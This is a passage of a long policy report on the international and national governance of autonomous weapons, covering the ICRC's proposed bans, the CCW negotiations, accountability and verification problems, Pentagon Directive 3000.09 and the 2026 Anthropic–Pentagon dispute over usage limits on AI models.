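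The duty to call off an attack is hard to fulfil with a drone that has no radio link. Its user has to set a time limit before launch or choose a place where little is likely to change. The user may also have to choose another weapon. If a piloted drone could reach the same target with less danger to civilians, the duty to take precautions favours using it.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that adds two bans to the existing rules. The first would cover autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC considers such weapons indiscriminate already and compares their use to "blind firing". Its examples are weapons with opaque software, weapons whose software keeps learning after launch, and complex swarms.

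However, testers can measure how often a recogniser is wrong even if nobody can read its rule, so a commander may be able to predict its error rate without being able to explain a single match. The word "sufficiently" leaves open whether the ban requires an explanation of each match or only a measured error rate. Requiring explanations would forbid nearly every weapon that recognises targets with a neural network. Accepting a measured error rate would allow far more weapons, but that rate may not hold in snow or on unfamiliar ground.

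For the second ban, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. This would outlaw drones that search for soldiers but still allow drones that search for tanks, even though tanks have people inside. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the "Terminator mode" test near Bakhmut would therefore clearly have breached the ban.

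An army could object that an enemy soldier advancing across a minefield is as lawful a target as a tank. The ICRC answers that he may surrender or be wounded a moment before the strike, and it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which this would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing. That answer is strong while recognition systems can't detect surrender, but would weaken if they could. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and that criminals and armed groups would get hold of them, and better recognition would not remove these concerns.

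Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, within limits. They could attack only objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and missiles, not a bus or building that becomes a military objective through its use. Their users would have to limit the area, duration and scale of the operation, and keep the weapons away from places with civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off. Where necessary, the weapons would have to destroy or disarm themselves.

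These limits would do little to restrict armies' use of the supervised, mostly defensive weapons that are common today, which the ICRC says are generally used where there are no civilians. They would restrict armies much more in a war like Ukraine's, where the front runs past villages and jamming cuts supervisors off from their weapons. The rule about civilians would by itself have forbidden an autonomous strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

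The ICRC wants states to act early, as they did in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people before the weapons had spread. States first tried restricting anti-personnel mines, and agreed on a full ban only after the mines had injured large numbers of civilians.

### What the experts agreed and what they dropped

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. In 2023 its parties asked a group of governmental experts to draw up, by consensus, the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years.

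The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 would have forbidden the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and that it can't significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning in flight, without a person's involvement. Before use, states should test the weapon with realistic simulations and take measures against automation bias.

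Most of these measures used the word "should", and the bans mainly repeated what humanitarian law already forbids. A state that follows existing law would have gained more detailed guidance but few new duties.

A further draft, in July 2026, called for tests in realistic and varied surroundings and required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By then the group had dropped the restriction to military objects, which the ICRC asked it to restore.

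In the last week of the meeting, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions to a text that most countries there supported, two diplomats told Le Poidevin of Reuters. The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the group cut, as do delegates from Brazil, Ireland and Norway in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript of a meeting held the following week.

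| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Specific ban on use | No specific ban |
| Human role | Human judgement and control, with detailed measures | Control and human judgement, with fewer measures |
| Reliability, predictability, traceability | Required in the July draft | No mention |
| Weapon changes its own mission parameters | Only with human involvement | No mention |
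| Legal review after a modification | Included | No mention |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No mention of design and development |
| Law covered | International law in general | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | Mentioned | No mention |

The final report keeps a description of autonomous weapons, restrictions on those that can't comply with humanitarian law, and the principle that responsibility can't pass to a machine. France praised the report's clear prohibitions, but Brazil complained that the group had diluted them.

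The cuts removed much of the agreed guidance on how a state should show that its weapon complies. For example, if a company updates a drone's recogniser every week, under the December draft its government should have reviewed each update that significantly affected the choice of targets. The final report doesn't address this, and even the American delegate said the group needed more time to settle when and how states should review modified weapons. The cuts did not make any weapon legal, however. As Panama's delegate pointed out, the elements are not binding and can't override the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons.

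The remaining wording may also mean less than it seems to. Türkiye and Austria both accepted the phrase "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Austria said at the later meeting that humans must always remain in control.

### Geneva, November 2026

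The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with these elements. Most states there wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Talks continued through the last night and ended just before five on Saturday morning, after delegates failed to overcome Russian objections.

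Jurist, a legal news service, attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The conference's final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, since the group will now work on an instrument instead of a list of its elements. But the group must again reach consensus, so the same governments can again delete whatever they dislike. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It had told the preparatory meeting in September that the old discussions were finished.

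Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW. States did this in the 1990s, when the convention produced only restrictions on anti-personnel mines, and agreed the landmine ban of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. In September, South Korea and South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against splitting the work between forums. Singapore's delegate said that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities.

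### Why states disagree

Russia argues that existing law applies in full and that nobody has made a convincing case for additional restrictions. Its delegate said in September that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm in war. The delegate also said that human control ensures compliance with the law, but that each state should choose its own form of control. This freedom can permit weapons like the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, which, according to the investigators, had no link to an operator.

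The United States favours voluntary norms. In September its delegate said that an instrument would need more detailed legal and technical work than before, over several years and perhaps in specialised subgroups. The technology is still changing, and a hasty definition could soon be out of date. Austria answered that another round of discussion would not settle the points on which the group had just failed to agree, and that in the meantime each state would interpret the law in its own way.

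China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate". It has long supported rules in principle, but its 2022 proposal defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly, as lethal ones that act without any human intervention, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve through learning. If a weapon must have all these features to count as unacceptable, a drone with a working abort order would not be banned. China could then support a treaty with little effect on its own programmes.

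Ukraine has reasons both to want a treaty and to fear one. Autonomous drones threaten its cities, and its own rules reportedly forbid AI in the final stage of an attack on soldiers. But heavy jamming makes such drones useful to its army, and a treaty that Russia refused to join would restrict Ukraine but not Russia. Ukraine was in the same position with the landmine ban, which it joined and Russia did not. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations under the ban because of the war.

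Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand pressed hardest for a binding protocol. They wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny. They argued that a decade of discussion had identified the issues and that negotiators could settle those that remained. New Zealand's delegate added that a treaty would give all its members the same obligations. Panama doubted that more of the same discussions would be worth the cost, and proposed at most five days of meetings if states only renewed the old mandate.

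Campaigners want the treaty to guarantee meaningful human control and to ban weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch says the treaty is urgent because armies are reportedly already using autonomous weapons. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate. By early September there were 70, a majority of the 128 parties. The coalition's November count of 98 states also includes those merely open to a binding instrument.

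Each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have allowed negotiations and then stayed out. Its objections suggest it expects even a treaty it never signs to have some effect, perhaps by making such weapons harder to sell or justify.

### Who is responsible for a wrong attack?

The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that existing law already holds people responsible for what these weapons do, because a person decides to launch them. A commander who sends one where she knows it can't tell civilians from soldiers is responsible for the result, much as she would be if she had fired blindly into a crowd.

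*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, disputes this. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who didn't know what the machine would attack may have had neither. Commanders are also liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a drone can't commit a crime, so this liability may not apply.

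The gap is narrower than this suggests, because a person can intend to attack a type of target as well as an individual. If a commander programs a drone to attack every person in a village, she intends to attack the villagers, whoever the first victim is. Operators who send a drone to a petrol station in an inhabited city have also made the most important decision. A court would ask whether the station was a lawful target and how many deaths the operators expected, and would be less concerned with which tank the software picked.

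Some courts accept less than intent. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter, normally requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

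Suppose a commander knows that 68 percent of her drone's attacks hit the wrong vehicle, and she launches it ten times. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the attacks hits the wrong vehicle is 0.32¹⁰, or about 1 in 90,000. It would be hard for her to claim she didn't know civilians would be hit.

Suppose the error rate is 1 in 1,000 and an army launches 1,000 drones. The chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The army's leaders know that a wrong attack is likely, but nobody knows which drone will make it, and each launch may have been reasonable. A court would be unlikely to convict anyone, just as it would not convict a careful gunner for a single stray shell.

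The critics' argument is strongest when knowledge of the danger is divided among several people. Suppose a company's engineers know that a drone's recognition software fails in snow. Their warning is on page 90 of a manual, and the army's buyers do not pass it on. A commander who does not know of the fault launches the drone in a snowstorm, without the engineers' knowledge, and it kills the driver of an excavator. Even if no individual is guilty of a crime, the state may owe compensation because it is responsible for what its forces do, but compensation would not punish anyone for the driver's death.

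Deaths can also go unpunished when remote pilots make honest mistakes. But with autonomous weapons, one fault in shared software can repeat the mistake in every drone that runs it. The evidence also differs, because investigators can ask a pilot what she saw and why she fired, but a drone leaves at best a record of its images, scores and settings.

The December draft would have helped narrow the gap by asking states to train their personnel in each weapon's capabilities and limitations. A commander who had been taught that her drone fails in snow, for example, could not claim that she didn't know. Traceability, which the group cut in September, would have helped establish who set the threshold, which version of the software was running and whether anyone had seen a warning. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the principle that responsibility can't pass to a machine, but that principle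 does not help a prosecutor who has no records.

### Could anyone verify compliance?

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty of limiting military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Suppose two states agree to keep a person in every decision to attack. If both comply, each gains 3 points. If one secretly cheats, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. Each state gains one more point by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 instead of 3.

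Detection can change this. If there is a probability *d* that the victim discovers the cheating in time to respond in kind, which leaves both with 1 point, cheating against an honest opponent is worth

(1 − d) × 4 + d × 1 = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3 when *d* is above one third. With these invented numbers, inspectors would need a fair chance of catching a violation, but would not have to catch every one. False accusations would also have to be rare, since they could end the agreement just as cheating does.

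Two otherwise identical drones can differ in a single setting, so that one waits for a pilot's approval and the other attacks by itself. An army could show inspectors a drone set to wait for approval, then change the setting after they left. Missile silos and chemical weapons are easier to detect, because silos are visible from space and chemicals leave traces that a laboratory can find.

Inspectors could compare software by its *hash*, a short code calculated from a program that changes if anyone alters the program. If 5 percent of a state's drones carried a forbidden version, inspectors who checked 59 random drones would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But the check covers only the drones that the state presents, on the day it presents them. Someone would also have to examine the approved version first, and few armies would let a rival's experts read code from which they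 could learn how to deceive the weapon.

A tamper-proof record of each flight's settings and approvals might be more acceptable if only a neutral body could open it, and only after a suspicious strike. A state that had kept to the rules could then use the record to prove it. For weapons with a working link, the record could be kept on the ground, where the explosion can't destroy it. The body would still need some assurance that the record was complete.

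Wreckage can provide evidence without the owner's consent, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. A drone with no receiver cannot have had a pilot in its last seconds, so a treaty that required a receiver on every attack drone would be easier to check than one that only required human control. But a receiver in the wreckage does not show that the software would have obeyed an order, or that anyone was there to send one.

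None of this was in the December draft, which did not provide for outside inspections. It encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and left each state to investigate its own incidents. The United States proposed similar exchanges in September to build confidence. Such exchanges could help states that want to comply learn from one another, but a state that was cheating could leave out the programme that broke the rules.

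The ban on blinding lasers has largely held without inspectors, which gives some hope that a treaty on autonomous weapons could too. But armies had little need for those lasers, and they have much stronger reasons to want drones that keep working when the enemy jams them.

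## National directives and limits set by AI companies

Without a treaty, the limits on what a weapon may do by itself come mainly from the military that owns it and sometimes from the company that supplies its software. The U.S. Department of Defense has the most detailed public rules, in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version was issued in January 2023.

### Does the Pentagon require a human in the loop?

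Many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe that its directive on autonomous weapons requires a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the directive was revised in 2023, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The revised directive doesn't contain the phrase either.

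The directive instead requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Approving each target would meet this requirement, but choosing the target profile, area and hours of operation before launch might also meet it, so a fully autonomous drone can comply.

According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of human judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But the vague wording makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a particular weapon operates with too little human judgement.

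### What the directive asks of designers and testers

The directive requires designers to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. Its definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations as well as faulty code. Both a false match and the Patriot launch that followed a misunderstood order would count as failures.

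The directive uses "minimize" to mean reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. An office that tolerates one wrong attack in 100 flights needs about a hundredth as much testing as one that tolerates one in 10,000, and both could claim to have followed the directive.

The rule on time and area is firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within limits of time and area that match its commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or request input from an operator. A drone without a radio link can't reach an operator, so it has to break off. But the directive does not require a link, and it no longer contains the 2012 rule against semi-autonomous weapons picking new targets after losing contact. A weapon meant to do this would count as autonomous and normally need approval from senior officials, which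 reduces the effect of the omission.

Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact, which could catch the kind of swarm error described earlier. After software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work.

### Who has to approve a weapon, and which weapons escape review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times, together with the head of research at the first review and the head of procurement at the second. They check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, whether the tests were realistic and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon. At the second review, they must also confirm that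 engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Many weapons don't need this review. The table applies the directive's categories to some examples.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance onto a tank that a pilot selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches | No | Supervised defence against objects |
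| The same kind of gun, set to fire at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Drone that hunts for rocket launchers while an operator can veto attacks | Yes | Supervised, but not defensive |
| Jammer that finds and blocks enemy radars by itself | No | Neither lethal nor physically destructive |
| Software agent that attacks a power grid's computers | No | The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons |
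| Uncrewed boat without weapons | No | The directive doesn't cover unarmed craft |

In July 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites it as an autonomous weapon, but automatic aiming alone does not make a weapon autonomous. If a marine decides on every shot, the Bullfrog is semi-autonomous and could avoid senior review. If it fires by itself to defend a base against a drone attack while a marine watches, it is autonomous but could still be exempt from senior review.

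A weapon can also be modified without a new review. Once approved, it needs another review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". An update to a recognition model might change every weight in its neural network, and its owners might still regard it as routine maintenance.

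In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The military must still test the weapon and allow for human judgement, but senior officials no longer check that it has done so. Engineers are also most likely to cut testing short when the need is urgent.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on waivers and more openness about reviews, and noted that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders couldn't tell which weapons had passed or failed.

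Congress has since required yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed. A later provision, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Part of the notice may be secret, and a unit could use the weapon for a month before the committees learn of the waiver.

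### The 2026 revision and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review, and CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Yearly revisions could help the directive keep up with the technology, but they also give every defence secretary a regular opportunity to relax the rules.

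An act of Congress would be harder to change than the directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law. It would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, have a means of stopping an attack and record how they selected their targets. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

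As Liang describes it, the bill is stricter than the directive in requiring supervision after launch, which is impossible for a drone with no receiver, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia. Under the directive, three officials could approve such a drone. The bill's record of target selection would also help investigators if a copy survived the explosion.

The Senate committee's draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The office that would have to test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's text would win final passage.

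The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials issued deadlines for the command exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

### Ukraine, China and Britain

Ukraine's reported rule against AI in the final stage of an attack on soldiers is stricter than the American directive, which would allow such an attack after review. Ukraine still uses many drones with terminal guidance, and the Crimea tests described earlier may comply if the rule protects only people. But a drone that attacks a fuel lorry without checking for a driver can kill a soldier the rule was meant to protect.

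China's 2021 position paper on military AI called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. China's later treaty proposal would ban only a very narrow class of weapons. In early 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised a swarm of about 200 drones. If each drone sent one approval request a minute and a proper check took 10 seconds, as in the earlier example, checking them all would take 34 people. One soldier can set such a swarm's task and perhaps recall it, but can't approve every target. The broadcast did not make clear whether the swarm would choose targets itself in a war.

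Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The defence ministry says this can mean supervision during the attack or limits that people set beforehand, so Britain doesn't always require a human in the loop. Two ministry scientists quoted by JURIST want modes of operation that require human input at specific steps of an attack.

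Britain's weapons include the Phalanx gun on its warships and the Brimstone missile. The first Brimstones could use their own radar to search for armoured vehicles after launch, and a pilot could set the missile to start searching only after it had passed friendly troops. The rules of engagement for operations in Afghanistan were stricter than national policy and required a person to select the target, so engineers added a laser seeker that let someone mark a single vehicle.

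### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict what armies do with their software. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's contracts had never included using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

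Anthropic refused, and its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Pentagon.) He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

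The government saw this as a question of who commands the armed forces. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that "military authority and operational control" belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". He argued that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

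The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. They also told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon could have taken the much narrower step of buying another company's model.

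In court, government lawyers described the label more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and that the label would not stop them from using it to write software for a Pentagon system, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately.

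Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts, according to its brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). The results in the two courts conflict.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Suspends the label under one law while the case continues |
| 8 April | Washington, appeals court | Refuses to suspend the label under the other law |
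| 27 August | San Francisco | Strikes down the first label, the federal ban and the order to contractors |
| 25 September | Washington, appeals court | Upholds the second label by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and called the record offered to justify its actions "slim". The appeals court majority in Washington found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It rejected the retaliation claim and considered it reasonable to treat a supplier as a risk after it had refused these uses (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

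After the September ruling, one label was still in force. Anthropic, which says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, was considering asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government would probably appeal the San Francisco judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but may not let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to lawful use of its models on classified systems a few days earlier.

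OpenAI's restriction sounds similar to Anthropic's but depends on rules that the Pentagon writes. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, so an autonomous weapon that passes senior review may not violate the agreement. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the rules in force when it was signed. That would protect the restriction if the Pentagon later relaxed its rules, but the rules at signing already allowed autonomous weapons.

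OpenAI also promised to supply its models only through the cloud, not for installation on weapons. This is a more practical obstacle, because a drone can't consult a model in a distant data centre after jamming has cut its link. A cloud model could still choose targets for a fleet before the drones lose contact, or for drones whose links keep working.

### Should a supplier have a say?

The best argument for letting a supplier limit how its model is used is that the supplier knows the model better than the buyer does. Its engineers have run tests that the army hasn't, and may know that the model is unreliable with unfamiliar images or long instructions. Permitting "any lawful use" does not make up for the army's lack of knowledge, because the law sets no maximum error rate, and an army can for some time lawfully use a weapon that its maker expects to fail.

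However, Anthropic's statement contains no error rates, so readers can't judge how unreliable the company thinks its models are. The robot tests described earlier don't show how often models choose the wrong target, because they measured how well models operate a machine. An independent test of targeting errors would be better evidence.

Opponents of such limits argue from democracy that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that a government has to answer for a lost battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a limit creates uncertainty for commanders when the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a product they depend on. The appeals court was worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A crew could die if their missile defence stopped working because its model classified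 an order as improper.

That danger is real, but the dispute is mainly over whether a company may keep a limit on its model's use along with the rest of its contract, and whether the government may punish it for trying. A company can refuse to sell its model for a particular weapon without having the power to switch the model off in battle, and an army can buy another model before the weapon reaches the field. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose other contractors and offered to help with the handover, while Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

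The June memorandum tries to settle the question through procurement. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects crews from a sudden shutdown and closes a route that a hacker could use. But a supplier that found a dangerous fault couldn't correct it until an official approved the change, so approval would have to be quick.

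The other common objection is that rivals will supply whatever one company refuses. Suppose five companies could provide a suitable model, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the army finds a supplier about two times in three. But companies don't decide independently. One that has watched a competitor lose billions of dollars is less likely to refuse, and the memorandum's preference for several suppliers also makes any single refusal less effective. States raise a similar objection. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American defence leaders think the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

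A company's refusal can still have some effect. The replacement model may be worse, and changing models takes time that testers can use. A refusal can also bring the question to public attention, as this one did. Several senators introduced bills on military AI in the months after the dispute.

### Where a supplier's control ends

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Russian developers had used AI to write software for attack drones. No clause in a Pentagon contract could have prevented this, because the developers were not Pentagon contractors and needed only the code, not a language model on the drone. The code keeps working after a company closes the developers' accounts.

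A supplier can look for such users and block them, but their requests may appear harmless. For example, a program that keeps a moving car in the centre of a picture could help someone film a rally or hit the car with a weapon. Strict filters would block many film-makers, and a careful weapons developer could divide the work into small tasks with no reference to a weapon. Blocking accounts probably slows such developers down more than it stops them. Military use also remained possible after the American dispute, since the government's lawyers said that the supply chain label did not forbid contractors to write military software with Claude.

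AI companies have even less control over models that anyone can download. A company that publishes such a model can attach conditions to its use, but it can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. In 2024, researchers from institutes that included part of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool built on Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company couldn't switch ChatBIT off.

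ChatBIT answered questions and did not fly drones. The image-recognition models that small drones can carry are much simpler than a chatbot, and many are free to download. Even if every large AI company perfectly enforced Anthropic's limit, an engineer could still train one of these models on pictures of tanks and install it on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
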